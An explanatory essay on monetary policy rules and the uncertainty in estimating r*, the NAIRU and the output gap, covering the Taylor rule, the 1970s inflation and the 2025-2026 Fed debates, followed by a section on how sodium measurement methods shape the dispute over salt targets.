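Friedman proposed that the central bank increase the stock of money by the same percentage every year, somewhere between 3% and 5%, whatever the economy was doing. The calculation uses velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar is spent on new output. Growth in money plus growth in velocity equals inflation plus growth in output. If output grows by 3% a year and velocity falls by 1%, money growth of 4% keeps prices stable. Walter Heller, who had been President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, objected that nobody should "lock the steering gear into place" on a winding road. Hetzel explains in *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics* that Friedman wanted rules for the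 government so that the price system could adjust as freely as possible.

The rule needed no forecasts, but it depended on velocity being predictable, which it wasn't in the 1980s. American banks had begun to pay interest on current accounts, and interest rates on other assets were falling, so people kept more of their wealth as money. In 1986 the stock of cash and current-account deposits grew by more than 15% while consumer prices rose by about 1%. If the Fed had held money growth to 4% that year, and people had still wanted to hold the extra money, spending would have had to fall sharply. Friedman had avoided most of the disputed models, but he relied on one of his own, which wrongly assumed that the demand for money was stable.

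### The temptation to surprise

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) and Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) made a separate argument for rules, which applies even to a central bank that understands the economy perfectly. Let *p* be inflation, measured from its target, and *e* the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap and firms hire more, so employment exceeds its sustainable level by *p* − *e*. The bank would like employment to be higher than that level by *k*, perhaps because taxes discourage work. Its loss is

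*p*² + (*p* − *e* − *k*)².

Once people have formed their expectations, the bank does best by choosing *p* = (*e* + *k*)/2. Suppose *k* is 2 and people trust the bank to hit its target, so that *e* is 0. The bank then picks inflation of 1, and its loss is 2, compared with 4 if it had kept its promise. But people can work this out. If they expect 1, the bank chooses 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it chooses 1.75. The bank does what they expect only when they expect 2. Inflation is then 2, employment is no higher than it would have been anyway, and the loss is 8. A bank that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of only 4. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, compares the gain from such a commitment to the gain from cooperation in game theory.

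This argument assumes that the bank and the public know the same equation and the same *k*, and that the public's expectations are right. It gives the bank a reason to make a commitment but doesn't help it choose one when economists disagree about how the economy works. The temptation disappears if the bank doesn't want employment above its sustainable level, since *k* is then zero. But a bank that overestimates that level would produce the same extra inflation by mistake, and promising to do its best would not prevent this.

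Many countries have given an independent central bank an inflation target instead of a formula. Alan Blinder, the former Fed vice chairman, wrote that societies rarely solve such problems by binding themselves rigidly, and that "enlightened discretion is the rule".

### The Taylor rule

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, wanted to keep the advantages of a rule without fixing the growth of money. He drew on a comparison of nine economic models, in which rules that moved the interest rate in response to prices and output did better than rules based on money or the exchange rate. The models did not agree on how large the response should be, so he picked round numbers:

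*r* = *p* + 0.5*y* + 0.5(*p* − 2) + 2.

Here *r* is the federal funds rate and *p* is now inflation itself, over the previous four quarters. The output gap, *y*, is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target, and the last 2 is the after-inflation interest rate that Taylor thought normal, close to the economy's trend growth of 2.2%. With inflation of 3% and an output gap of zero, the rule gives 3 + 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5%. If inflation rises to 4%, it gives 7%. The rate rises by half a point for each point of output gap and by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Because the rate rises by more than inflation does, borrowing becomes more expensive even after inflation, which slows demand.

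Taylor found that his formula matched the Fed's actual rate closely from 1987 to 1992, although nobody at the Fed had been using it. The main exception was in 1987, when the Fed cut its rate after the stock market crash.

Taylor did not want anyone to follow his formula mechanically. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, oil rose from $21 a barrel to $46 by mid-October, and the rule, taken literally, would have required a higher interest rate. He thought raising rates would have been a mistake because the shock looked temporary. The price of oil for delivery a year or so later had risen by only about $4. His definition of a policy rule allows such judgements, as long as policymakers don't start from scratch at each meeting. In *Rules Versus Discretion* (2017), he acknowledged that the line between rules and discretion is hard to draw in practice.

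### Testing simple rules across models

A rule is more useful in a dispute if it works under several of the disputed models. Levin and colleagues tested this in 1998 with four models of the American economy, including the Fed staff's and Taylor's own. They looked for rules that kept inflation and output steady without large swings in the interest rate. The best simple rules used inflation and the output gap to set the change in the rate, rather than its level as in Taylor's formula. In the Fed staff's model, switching to such a rule could reduce the standard deviation of output by a percentage point. When people expect a small rise in the interest rate to last, long-term rates, which affect spending most in all four models, move at once.

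Levin and his colleagues then ran two of these rules from the Fed staff's model in the other three. Both came close to the best result that any simple rule could achieve. They also tested rules with eight or twelve settings, tuned to one of the smaller models. These did nearly as well as simple rules in two of the other models, but much worse in Taylor's. One likely reason is that inflation is very persistent in the model they were tuned to, while in Taylor's it dies out within about a year. A rule with twelve settings can be fitted closely to such details, and it performs badly where they differ. A bank loses very little by keeping its rule simple, because the extra settings barely improved results even in the model they were tuned to.

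The complex rules failed clearly in only one model of three, which is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests. The four models are also similar, since in all of them households and firms correctly anticipate how the central bank will behave. When Levin and Williams added a model in which people base their expectations on the past, policies that built heavily on the previous interest rate, as the best-performing rules in 1998 had, made the economy unstable.

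### The case for judgement

Svensson (2002), in *What Is Wrong with Taylor Rules?*, argued that no central bank should commit to a formula like Taylor's. The formula responds only to inflation and output, but other things matter too, especially in a small country whose prices depend on its exchange rate. It also leaves out what officials know but cannot put in a model, such as the likely effect of a market crash before that effect shows up in the data. A bank that has committed to a rule cannot use what it later learns without breaking or rewriting the rule. No central bank had made such a commitment, and even the formulas that best fitted the Fed's past behaviour left a third or more of the variation in its rate changes unexplained.

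The limits of a fixed rule are clearest in a crisis. In 2009 some versions of the Taylor rule implied a policy rate several percentage points below zero, which the Fed could not set, and no version specified how many bonds to buy. A committee could add a clause after each new kind of crisis, but the rule would soon become complicated, and the next crisis would probably be different.

Svensson also criticized the suggestion that a bank could treat the formula as a guideline, because outsiders cannot tell a good departure from a bad one unless the bank says in advance when it will depart. He preferred a commitment to an objective. The Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank, for example, had a rule of thumb to normally set the interest rate so that forecast inflation would be on target about two years ahead.

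That approach uses everything the bank knows, but it brings back the problem that rules were meant to avoid, because the forecast depends on a disputed model. In COMPASS, inflation always returned to 2%. A committee that relied on such a model could forecast inflation near the target in two years and do nothing, however high inflation was at the time. Taylor's formula uses past inflation, so it cannot make that mistake, but it sets interest rates too high when inflation is about to fall by itself, as Taylor expected in 1990. Which mistake is worse depends on how persistent inflation is, which economists dispute.

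### The fight in Congress

Some American politicians wanted to settle the matter by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Formulation of Monetary Policy by the Federal Reserve*, written when Alan Greenspan was chairman, noted that a "surprising number of economists" would replace the FOMC's judgement with a simple rule. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2015 and 2017 that went less far, but the Senate passed neither. They would have required the Fed to choose its own rule, publish it, and explain how and why it differed from a reference rule that used Taylor's original numbers. The Fed could have departed from its rule if it gave reasons, and Congress's auditors would have checked whether it complied.

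Taylor supported the idea. Janet Yellen, then Fed chair, told Congress in 2014 that committing to a mathematical rule would be a "grave mistake". Svensson reports that in 1995, as a Fed governor, she had told the FOMC that a formula much like Taylor's described its recent behaviour tolerably well, and that following such a rule was "what sensible central banks do". These views are consistent, because a committee may behave much as a rule prescribes and still not want auditors to check every departure. The bills' supporters replied, fairly, that they were asking the Fed only to explain its departures, not to obey the rule. But a formal finding that the Fed had broken its rule could help politicians who dislike a rate rise to put pressure on it, which its independence is supposed to prevent.

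### Rules as published benchmarks

The Fed has voluntarily adopted part of the idea. Since July 2017, a month after the House passed the second bill, most of its twice-yearly reports to Congress have compared the policy rate with the rates that several simple rules would prescribe.

The Bank of England began to publish its own set in November 2025, and its *Annex 1 of the November 2025 Monetary Policy Report* (2025) gives three formulas. Two are versions of the Taylor rule, one using current data and the other forecasts for five quarters ahead. Both move the policy rate only 15% of the way each quarter towards the level that inflation and the output gap imply, so the rate covers about half the distance in a year. The third sets the change in the rate, as the best rules did in the 1998 tests. The staff also calculated the path that minimises a loss function. The table shows the policy rate,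 in per cent, that each method implied for the end of 2027.

| | Main forecast | Inflation persists | Demand is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor-type rule, current data | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Taylor-type rule, forecasts | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Rule for the change in the rate | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Lowest loss | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Path implied by markets | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

On the main forecast, the methods' highest and lowest results are 0.6 points apart. No method's result changes by more than 0.5 points between the scenarios, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the choice of scenario. The staff ran every method in a version of COMPASS, so the table compares rules but not rival models of the economy.

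The design of a rule can also settle a disputed question without anyone noticing. The 2025 formula for current data gave energy inflation a quarter of the weight of other inflation. In November 2026, with energy prices rising sharply, the Bank of England illustrated its options with a rule of this type that used only non-energy inflation and the output gap. Leaving out energy inflation is sensible if the energy shock mostly passes by itself, but the MPC was trying to decide whether it would. The Bank says such rules inform the committee and "do not translate mechanically" into its decisions.

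The Fed's decision in October 2026 to keep its rate at 3.75% to 4% was a harder test, because the rules generally implied a higher rate. Chinn (2026), in *The Taylor Rule and Today’s Dissents*, noted that online calculators, including one run by the Atlanta Fed, generally indicated that the rate was too low, and thought this might explain why two members voted for a rise. With August's inflation of 3.6% and an output gap of zero, Taylor's original rule gives 6.4%. A gradual version that starts from 3.9% and moves 15% of the way to that figure gives about 4.3%, still a larger rise than the quarter point the two members wanted.

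Kevin Warsh's main defence was productivity. He thinks it is growing fast enough for the economy to expand without adding to inflation (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). If so, output could be below its potential even in a strong economy. But output would have to be 5% below potential to bring Taylor's formula down to 3.9%, and faster growth would probably also raise the normal interest rate, which would raise the rate the formula gives. Warsh could have argued instead that tariffs and energy had raised inflation temporarily. For 3.9% to fit the formula with no output gap, underlying inflation would have to be about 1.9%.

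This shows how much a defender of the Fed's decision has to explain, but it does not prove that the Fed was wrong, because the output gap and the normal interest rate are both estimates. Rainey reports that Warsh generally sidestepped questions about why the Fed had not raised its rate. The failed bills would have required the Fed to answer in writing, whereas a benchmark it publishes voluntarily only makes the question easier to ask.

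## Steering by quantities that cannot be observed

A central bank that uses Taylor's rule needs two numbers it cannot observe directly. The first is the natural rate of interest (r*, or "r star"), the inflation-adjusted interest rate that would neither speed up nor slow down the economy. The second is the output gap, the difference between actual output and potential output, which is what the economy could produce without rising inflation. Many officials judge the gap by comparing unemployment with the NAIRU, the unemployment rate below which inflation tends to rise. Economists estimate r*, potential output and the NAIRU from past output, unemployment and inflation.

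### Finding the NAIRU

Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, plotted the yearly change in American inflation against unemployment the year before, using data from 1962 to 1995. The line that fits best is

change in inflation = 2.73 − 0.44 × unemployment.

Inflation holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, so the estimated NAIRU is 2.73 / 0.44 = 6.2%. Fuller versions add energy prices and more lags, and let the NAIRU drift over time.

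The slope of such a line is fairly certain, but the point where it crosses zero, which is the estimated NAIRU, is not. An unnoticed influence that added 0.44 points to inflation every year would move that estimate by one percentage point. In nine of the years between 1963 and 1995, inflation changed by no more than 0.3 points, yet unemployment in the preceding years ranged from 3.8% to 7.5%.

To measure the uncertainty, Staiger and colleagues tested a range of values for the NAIRU and kept those they could not reject statistically. Their best estimates for the mid-1990s were between 5.5% and 5.9%, but with a broad measure of inflation the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.3% to 7.3%. That interval included both of the values economists were debating at the time, 5.5% and 6%.

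Okun's law is a rule of thumb for estimating the output gap from unemployment. In the 1970s economists estimated that each point of unemployment above the NAIRU meant about 3% of lost output, and they now use 2% to 2.5%. Even at 2%, an interval 3 points wide for the NAIRU implies an interval 6 points wide for the output gap.

### The Laubach-Williams method

The best-known estimates of r* come from a method that Thomas Laubach and John Williams, later president of the New York Fed, developed at the Federal Reserve Board. In their model, *y* is the output gap, *p* is inflation and *r* is the policy rate minus expected inflation. Leaving out some of the lags, the main equations are

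*y* = *a* × (last quarter's *y*) − *b* × (last quarter's *r* − r*) + a random shock

*p* = past inflation + *k* × (last quarter's *y*) + import and oil prices + a random shock

r* = *cg* + *z*.

In words, output weakens when the real interest rate is above the natural rate, r*, and inflation falls when output is below potential. The natural rate depends on the economy's trend growth, *g*, and on *z*, which covers all other influences on the rate, such as how willing people are to save. Potential output grows by *g* each quarter, and both *g* and *z* wander at random.

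Economists can observe output, inflation, the policy rate, and import and oil prices. They infer potential output, *g* and *z* with a Kalman filter, a procedure that updates estimates as data arrive. Each quarter, the filter predicts output and inflation from its previous estimates. If output is weaker than predicted, the filter attributes part of the surprise to a passing shock and treats part as evidence that r* is lower than previously estimated. The split depends on how much r* normally moves, which is hard to estimate. The standard statistical technique produced an estimate of zero movement, so the economists used a different technique.

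Laubach and Williams (2001), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, estimated that the natural rate, r*, had moved between about 1.25% and 4.5% since 1961. The average standard error was about 2 points, so a 95% interval would be roughly 8 points wide, more than twice the range of the estimates themselves. In other versions of the model, the standard error for r* ran from 1 to 2.5 points. The standard error for potential output was usually between 2% and 4.5%.

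The estimates are this imprecise because the data contain so little information about r*. In the main version, *b* is about 0.10 and *k* about 0.04, so a real interest rate one point above r* lowers output by about 0.1% at first, which lowers inflation the next quarter by 0.004 points. Random shocks typically move inflation by 0.7 points a quarter. The effect of a wrong interest rate builds up over the years, but so do the effects of many other influences.

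Fiorentini, Galesi and colleagues (2026), in *Unobservable no more*, proved that if either *b* or *k* is zero, r* cannot be recovered, even by someone who knows every other number in the model. They estimated both at about 0.07 in a current version of the model. They could narrow the bands considerably by assuming that the real rate never drifts permanently away from r*. That assumption is plausible, but it makes the estimate depend more on what the central bank has been doing. Piti Disyatat, one of a group of central bank researchers who questioned r* as a guide, told Reuters that "lower rates beget lower rates" (Schneider, 2018, *No more neutral rate?*). If he is right, a central bank that follows r* is partly responding to the effects of its own past decisions.

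The method can also produce large estimates of how much *z* moved when *z* was constant, as *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* showed by applying a later version to artificial data.

### What an error in r* does to policy

Taylor's rule adds r* to the other terms, so any error in r* changes the prescribed policy rate by the same amount. The rule gave 6.4% for October 2026 with r* set at 2%. It would have given 5.4% with r* at 1%, and 4.4% with r* at zero. One standard error in r* is 2 points, as large as eight ordinary quarter-point rate changes.

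The effect on inflation can be even larger. In the long run, the real interest rate has to equal the true r*. If the bank's estimate of r* is one percentage point too low, the rule sets a high enough real rate only when inflation is above target. Taylor's formula raises the real rate by half a point for each point of excess inflation, so inflation settles 2 points above target.

Laubach and Williams simulated the American economy under Taylor's rule to measure how much such errors worsened policy. The loss was 34% higher for a bank that used the filter's estimates as they became available than for one that knew r*, and 53% higher for a bank that assumed a constant 3%. Even poor estimates were therefore better than a fixed assumption. But the simulated bank had an easier task than a real one, because it used the right model, knew the output gap exactly, and even in the constant case knew the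 correct average for r*.

### The 1970s as officials saw them

Officials in the 1970s did not know the output gap exactly. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) compared the gaps the US government published at the time with the estimates available in 1999. The published figures overstated the economy's spare capacity by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975.

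Part of the error was in output itself, which statisticians had underestimated by perhaps 5% in 1975. The rest was in potential output. In 1970 officials expected it to grow by 4.3% a year, close to the pace of the previous two decades, but actual growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8%. They also assumed that unemployment could safely be as low as 4%, but later estimates put the NAIRU of that time at about 6%. Under the version of Okun's law used at the time, that mistake alone produced an error equal to 6% of output.

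Estimates of potential output affected decisions. In August 1970, with inflation above 4%, the FOMC was split six to six over whether to loosen policy further. One governor argued for loosening because the staff's projections implied that output would still be 5.5% to 6% below potential the following spring, and the committee did loosen policy.

Taylor had shown that his rule, using later data, would have set much higher interest rates in the 1970s, which suggested it would have prevented the inflation. Orphanides applied the rule to the data available at the time and got rates close to those the Fed set. The formula gives equal weight to excess inflation and the output gap, so a lasting 6-point error in the gap would be consistent with inflation of 8% instead of 2%.

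Orphanides (2002) repeated the exercise with the Fed staff's forecasts in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*. The forecasts had underestimated inflation by about a percentage point on average, and a plausible reconstruction of what people then believed the NAIRU to be was more than a point too low. In his version of the rule, each one-point error had the same effect as raising the inflation target by 3 points. He concluded that the Fed had followed what most economists would still call good practice, and that its mistake was to aim at full employment when nobody could measure it.

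Taylor objected that the White House's estimates of the output gap had become political, and that serious analysts, including the Fed's chairman Arthur Burns, ignored them. In *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) reviewed the research of the period and found that by 1975 economists had largely settled on a NAIRU of about 5.5%, not 4%. When they measured the gap using simple trends available at the time, Taylor's rule gave consistently higher interest rates than the Fed set. They also found that the Fed had cut its rate by 0.7 to 1 point for each point of output gap, rather than the half point in Taylor's rule.

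Some of Orphanides's own evidence supports this objection. During 1976 the Fed kept its rate about 2 points above what the rule implied with the published output gap, as if officials had already discounted that gap by 4 points. But even if the objection is right, some measurement error remains. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell still think a reasonable person in 1975 would have put output about 10% below potential.

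Nelson (2004), in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*, thinks officials' main mistake was about the cause of inflation. They blamed unions, oil and food prices, and relied on wage and price controls while using monetary policy to support employment. He accepts mismeasurement of the output gap as a supplementary cause. He doubts that the mismeasurement was political, because a government gains nothing by exaggerating how far the economy is below its potential, and Jimmy Carter attacked President Ford over that shortfall in 1976.

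Nelson's account also answers Svensson's question of why years of high inflation did not persuade officials that their estimates of the gap were wrong. If they thought something other than the gap was causing inflation, high inflation gave them no reason to revise those estimates. This account seems the most convincing because it explains why such a large error lasted so long.

### Low unemployment without inflation

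In the 1990s the error was in the opposite direction. Estrella and Mishkin noted that unemployment fell below 6% in 1995 and stayed there without any increase in inflation. By mid-1996 unemployment was below most estimates of the NAIRU, and support for a higher interest rate was growing on the FOMC. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, suspected that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed, and persuaded the committee to wait. The committee raised its rate only once between mid-1996 and late 1998.

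Unemployment averaged 5.4% in 1996 and 4.5% in 1998. The relation that Staiger and colleagues had estimated implied that inflation would rise by roughly one percentage point. Instead, consumer price inflation fell from about 3% to 1.6%, although cheaper oil and imports account for part of the fall.

Some uncertainty about potential output and r* remains even in hindsight. In the main version of the Laubach-Williams model, output at the end of 2000 was estimated at about 1% below potential. When Laubach and Williams added data on hours worked, the estimate changed to 0.6% above potential, and the estimate of r* rose from 3.1% to 4%.

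After the financial crisis, FOMC members lowered their estimate of the long-run unemployment rate each time unemployment fell below the estimate and inflation did not rise. In December 2013 most of them expected the rate to settle between 5.2% and 5.8%. By December 2019 their median estimate was 4.1%, actual unemployment was about 3.5%, and inflation was still below 2%.

In August 2018, Fed chair Jerome Powell compared the FOMC to sailors steering by stars that keep moving, a reference to the asterisk economists use to mark natural rates. Powell (2018), in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, said that many estimates of both the natural rate of unemployment and the neutral interest rate (r*) had fallen by about a percentage point in five years. The lower natural rate of unemployment meant jobs for another 1.6 million people, and the lower neutral rate meant that policy had been less stimulating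 than the FOMC thought.

Powell contrasted the officials of the 1970s, who relied too much on estimates of quantities that cannot be observed, with Greenspan, who had asked the committee to wait one more meeting for clearer signs of inflation. Waiting was safer in the 1990s because people expected low inflation, so a late response would have done less damage. The Fed's patience worked out badly in 2021. Powell himself warned that a weak first response could be harmful if inflation expectations began to drift.

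### Responding to changes instead of levels

In 2002 Orphanides and Williams, who had helped to invent the best-known way of measuring r*, proposed a way to do without it. Under a difference rule, the bank starts from its current policy rate and changes it in response to inflation and to changes in economic activity. With invented numbers, such a rule might be

change in the policy rate = 0.25 × (inflation − 2) − (change in unemployment).

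The difference rule uses neither r* nor the NAIRU. Suppose unemployment is steady at 6%, which is the true NAIRU, but the bank believes the NAIRU is 4%. A rule that cuts the policy rate by a point for each point of unemployment above the bank's estimate of the NAIRU keeps the rate 2 points too low for as long as the bank holds that belief. Under the difference rule, if inflation is 4%, the bank raises its rate by half a point every quarter until inflation starts to fall or unemployment starts to rise, whatever it believes the NAIRU to be.

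A version that uses output has to compare growth with trend growth, which is still an estimate. But Laubach and Williams's standard error for trend growth was about half a percentage point, much smaller than their error for the level of potential output.

A bank that follows a difference rule ignores information that is sometimes good. Suppose unemployment has been stuck at 9% for a year, inflation is 2%, and everyone agrees that the NAIRU is near 5%. A rule based on levels would set the rate about 4 points lower than at full employment. The difference rule leaves the rate where it is, because nothing is changing. Difference rules also set the new rate by adjusting the previous one, which made the economy unstable in the backward-looking model that Levin and Williams tested.

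Orphanides and Williams argued that the risk was worth taking, because a bank does more damage by wrongly trusting its estimates than by wrongly distrusting them. *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations* later reported a simulation in which a difference rule would have made the 1960s and 1970s almost as stable as the calm decades that followed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model of how people form expectations. Powell drew a more modest lesson from this research, which was to put less weight on the level of unemployment.

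### Miran's case for a much lower r*

In his first speech as a Fed governor, *Nonmonetary Forces and Appropriate Monetary Policy*, Stephen Miran (2025) argued that others had missed a sharp fall in r*. The policy rate was 4% to 4.25% in September 2025, and he thought it should be about 2.5%. He reached that figure by adjusting a Taylor rule for recent changes in policy and rents.

| | Effect on the policy rate |
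|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.26 |
| Slower rent increases | −0.47 to −0.60 |
| Lower r* from trade policy | −0.62 to −0.73 |
| Lower r* from slower population growth | −0.36 |
| Lower r* from the 2025 tax law | −0.06 to −0.31 |
| Higher r* from deregulation and energy policy | +0.04 to +0.20 |
| Output gap: deregulation and energy policy | −0.11 to −0.32 |
| Output gap: tax law | +0.08 |
| Result (midpoint) | 2.49 |

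The largest effect on r* comes from trade. Miran expected tariffs to reduce government borrowing by about 1.3% of GDP. When the government borrows less, more savings are available to other borrowers, which lowers r*, the interest rate that balances saving and investment. Published estimates imply, on average, that r* falls by nearly 0.4 percentage points when borrowing falls by 1% of GDP, so the tariffs would lower it by about half a point. Foreign loan guarantees accounted for the rest of the trade effect.

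Miran was right that standard estimates adjust slowly. The filter in the Laubach-Williams model removes about a tenth of the error each quarter, so halving a sudden error would take more than a year and a half. But many of his steps are open to doubt. A paper he cites in a footnote implies that tariffs lower short-term interest rates by 0.3 percentage points at first, and that rates then climb back to slightly above where they began. His answer also depends on his starting point, which gave two-thirds of the weight to models that put r* at 1.3% and one-third to bond prices that put it at 2.3%. With bond prices alone, his answer would have been above 3%.

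Miran did not persuade his colleagues. He cast the only vote against the September decision, preferring a half-point cut to a quarter-point one (RISMedia, 2025). Bloomberg's *Fed's Miran Makes an Outlier's Argument for Cutting Rates* (2025) noted that his view matched President Trump's demands.

Events since then are evidence against his view. He had warned that tight policy risked unnecessary layoffs. The Fed's rate never fell below 3.5%, a percentage point above his figure, yet unemployment in August 2026 was 4.1%, close to the 4% he had used as its natural rate, and inflation was higher than when he spoke. This is not proof that he was wrong, because energy prices explain some of the inflation and heavy investment in AI may have raised r* in the meantime.

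### Whether AI raises or lowers r*

Kevin Warsh reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. Before he became Fed chairman, he called AI "the most powerful wave of productivity growth in modern times", according to GlobeSt's *Debate Over AI Growth Pits Fed Exec Against Trump's Pick for Chair* (2026). The television station KEYT reported that he expected AI to hold down inflation, and wanted the Fed to repeat the leap of faith it took under Greenspan and lean towards lower rates.

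Two members of the Fed's board disagreed in February 2026, in remarks reported in The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026). Michael Barr said that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Philip Jefferson, the vice chairman, said that a lasting rise in productivity growth would probably raise r*, at least temporarily. It would do so because firms borrow to invest in the new technology and households that expect to be richer save less. Miran had made the same assumption when he counted deregulation as raising r*.

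Both sides can be right about part of the effect. Suppose AI raises trend growth from 2% to 3%. Laubach and Williams estimated that r* moves about one for one with trend growth, so r* rises by a point and Taylor's rule adds a point to the policy rate. Potential output also grows by an extra 1% each year. If demand grows as it would have anyway, the output gap falls by an extra point each year, which takes half a point a year off the policy rate. The policy rate should then be half a point above its original level after one year, back at that level after two, and half a point below it after three.

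But demand will change too, perhaps before supply does. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued that this depends on whether people see the boom coming, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). In 1995 few people did, so supply grew faster than spending. By 1999 the boom was widely recognized, and people were spending money they expected to earn later. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* suggests that 2026 is more like 1999 than 1995, since investment in AI was clearly adding to demand but had not yet shown up in the aggregate productivity statistics.

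The link between productivity and r* is uncertain. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, finds little empirical support for it. Laubach and Williams warned that their one-for-one estimate might be partly spurious, because two series that both wander at random can appear related by chance. MacroMicro describes and disputes another argument for a lower r*, which is that AI could shift income from workers to shareholders who save more of it.

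The comparison with Greenspan is weaker than it looks, even if Warsh is right about productivity. Greenspan declined to raise rates when the policy rate was already 5.25%, more than 2 points above inflation, and inflation was falling. In October 2026 the Fed's rate was only about 0.3 points above inflation of 3.6%. That would be roughly neutral if r* were near zero, as Miran thought, but about a point below neutral if r* were 1.3%.

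A difference rule would let the FOMC set its rate without settling this dispute. With inflation at 3.6% and unemployment steady, the invented rule above would raise the rate by 0.4 points a quarter, whatever AI had done to r*. But the committee would still have to decide how much of that inflation came from tariffs and energy and would fade on its own.

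## Setting a salt target when the risk curve is disputed

Nutrition researchers can measure how much salt a person eats, whereas economists cannot measure the natural rate of interest. But measuring salt intake well is slow and unpopular with participants, and some of the largest studies have used a quicker method. Much of the long dispute about how little salt people should eat is about whether that method is accurate.

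A gram of salt contains about 400 mg of sodium. Americans eat about 3,400 mg of sodium a day, while the Dietary Guidelines advise people aged 14 and over to stay under 2,300 mg. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises adults to stay under 2,000 mg, equal to the 5 g of salt that the US senators settled on in 1977.

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that very high salt intake raises blood pressure and leads to heart attacks and strokes. One camp thinks the risk keeps falling as people eat less salt, at least down to the official limits. The other thinks the risk follows a J-curve, lowest at a moderate intake and higher on both sides. When sodium is scarce, the kidneys trigger the release of hormones that conserve it and narrow the blood vessels, and supporters of the J-curve suspect that this does harm over the years. A low-salt diet does lower blood pressure. In a trial of 213 people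 aged 50 to 75, one week on the diet lowered systolic pressure by about 6 millimetres of mercury, according to MDedge's *Low-salt diet cut BP by 6 mm Hg in 1 week* (2023). But blood pressure is only a proxy for heart attacks, strokes and deaths, which are what the dispute is about.

### What the large studies found

The best-known evidence for the J-curve comes from PURE, a study of people in 17 countries. Martin O'Donnell, Andrew Mente and colleagues reported its results in 2014 in *Urinary sodium and potassium excretion, mortality, and cardiovascular events*. They estimated sodium intake from one morning urine sample for each of 101,945 people and followed them for an average of 3.7 years, during which 3,317 died or had a major cardiovascular event. Compared with people who consumed between 4,000 and 6,000 mg of sodium a day, those at 7,000 mg or more had 15% higher odds of dying or having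 such an event, and those below 3,000 mg had 27% higher odds. If those figures are right, the average American already eats a safe amount and the official limit is too low.

Nancy Cook of Harvard and her colleagues reached a different result by studying fewer people, whose salt intake was measured much more accurately. In the Trials of Hypertension Prevention, which began in the late 1980s, investigators taught some participants to eat less salt and collected several 24-hour urine samples from everyone. Ten to fifteen years after the trials ended, the groups taught to eat less salt had about 25% fewer cardiovascular events than the others. The comparison was randomised, but nearly a quarter of participants did not respond to the follow-up.

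Cook's team also looked at 2,275 participants who had received no advice on salt. Their risk rose by 17% for each extra 1,000 mg of sodium a day, with no sign of a J-curve. People below 2,300 mg had a 32% lower risk than those between 3,600 and 4,800 mg, but there were only 193 events in all, so the confidence interval was wide, from 66% lower to 37% higher.

An international team later combined participants from these trials with four other groups of generally healthy adults in the United States and the Netherlands. All 10,709 people had given at least two 24-hour urine samples. Over about nine years, 571 of them had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The risk rose by 18% for each additional 1,000 mg of daily sodium (confidence interval 8% to 29%), and the increase appeared to follow a straight line from about 2,000 to 6,000 mg.

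That is good evidence against a J-curve that turns upward at 3,000 mg. The data provide little information about intakes below 2,000 mg, because few participants consumed so little sodium. The team also found no link between sodium and deaths from all causes combined, perhaps because only 22% of the deaths were cardiovascular.

### How the measurement can create a J-curve

About 90% of the sodium people eat leaves the body in urine, so a full day's urine gives a good estimate of that day's intake. Intake varies from day to day, so researchers need several 24-hour samples per person. With only one, the pooled estimate of 18% fell to 10%.

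The PURE researchers instead used the Kawasaki formula, which Japanese researchers developed for a single morning sample. In simplified form it is

estimated sodium = 16.3 × √(sodium in the sample / creatinine in the sample × predicted daily creatinine).

Creatinine is a waste product that muscles release at a fairly steady rate, so dividing by it corrects for diluted urine. The formula predicts a person's daily creatinine from age, sex, height and weight.

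The square root narrows the spread of the estimates. If two people are otherwise alike but one has four times the other's ratio of sodium to creatinine, that person's estimate is only twice as high. *No U‐turn on sodium reduction* explains that estimates from single samples tend to be too high for people who eat little sodium and too low for people who eat a lot.

The formula's sodium estimate also depends on age and weight. If two men of roughly average height have identical urine samples, the estimate for a 75-year-old who weighs 60 kg is about 23% lower than for a 40-year-old who weighs 80 kg. The adjustment is reasonable on average, since older and thinner men produce less creatinine. But any error in it moves frail people, who are likely to die sooner whatever they eat, into the low-sodium group. Analysts can adjust for age and weight afterwards, though probably not perfectly.

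In an early test on 91 healthy Japanese adults, listed in the European review *Dietary reference values for sodium*, the formula's average estimate was close to the average from 24-hour urine samples. But the correlation between each person's estimate and their 24-hour result was only 0.53. The formula is therefore much better at estimating a country's average salt intake than at identifying who eats little salt, and a study of risk needs to identify those people.

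The most direct test is to apply both methods in one study. *The importance of a valid assessment of salt intake in individuals*, a statement by the British and Irish Hypertension Society, describes such a comparison. The risk of death fell steadily with salt intake, down to 3 g of salt (1,200 mg of sodium) a day, when intake was measured with repeated 24-hour samples, but followed a J-curve when it was estimated with the Kawasaki formula. *Spot Urine Formulas to Estimate 24-Hour Urinary Sodium Excretion*, which used data from more than 10,000 visits to participants in Bangladesh, shows that formulas can also distort the link between salt intake and blood pressure.

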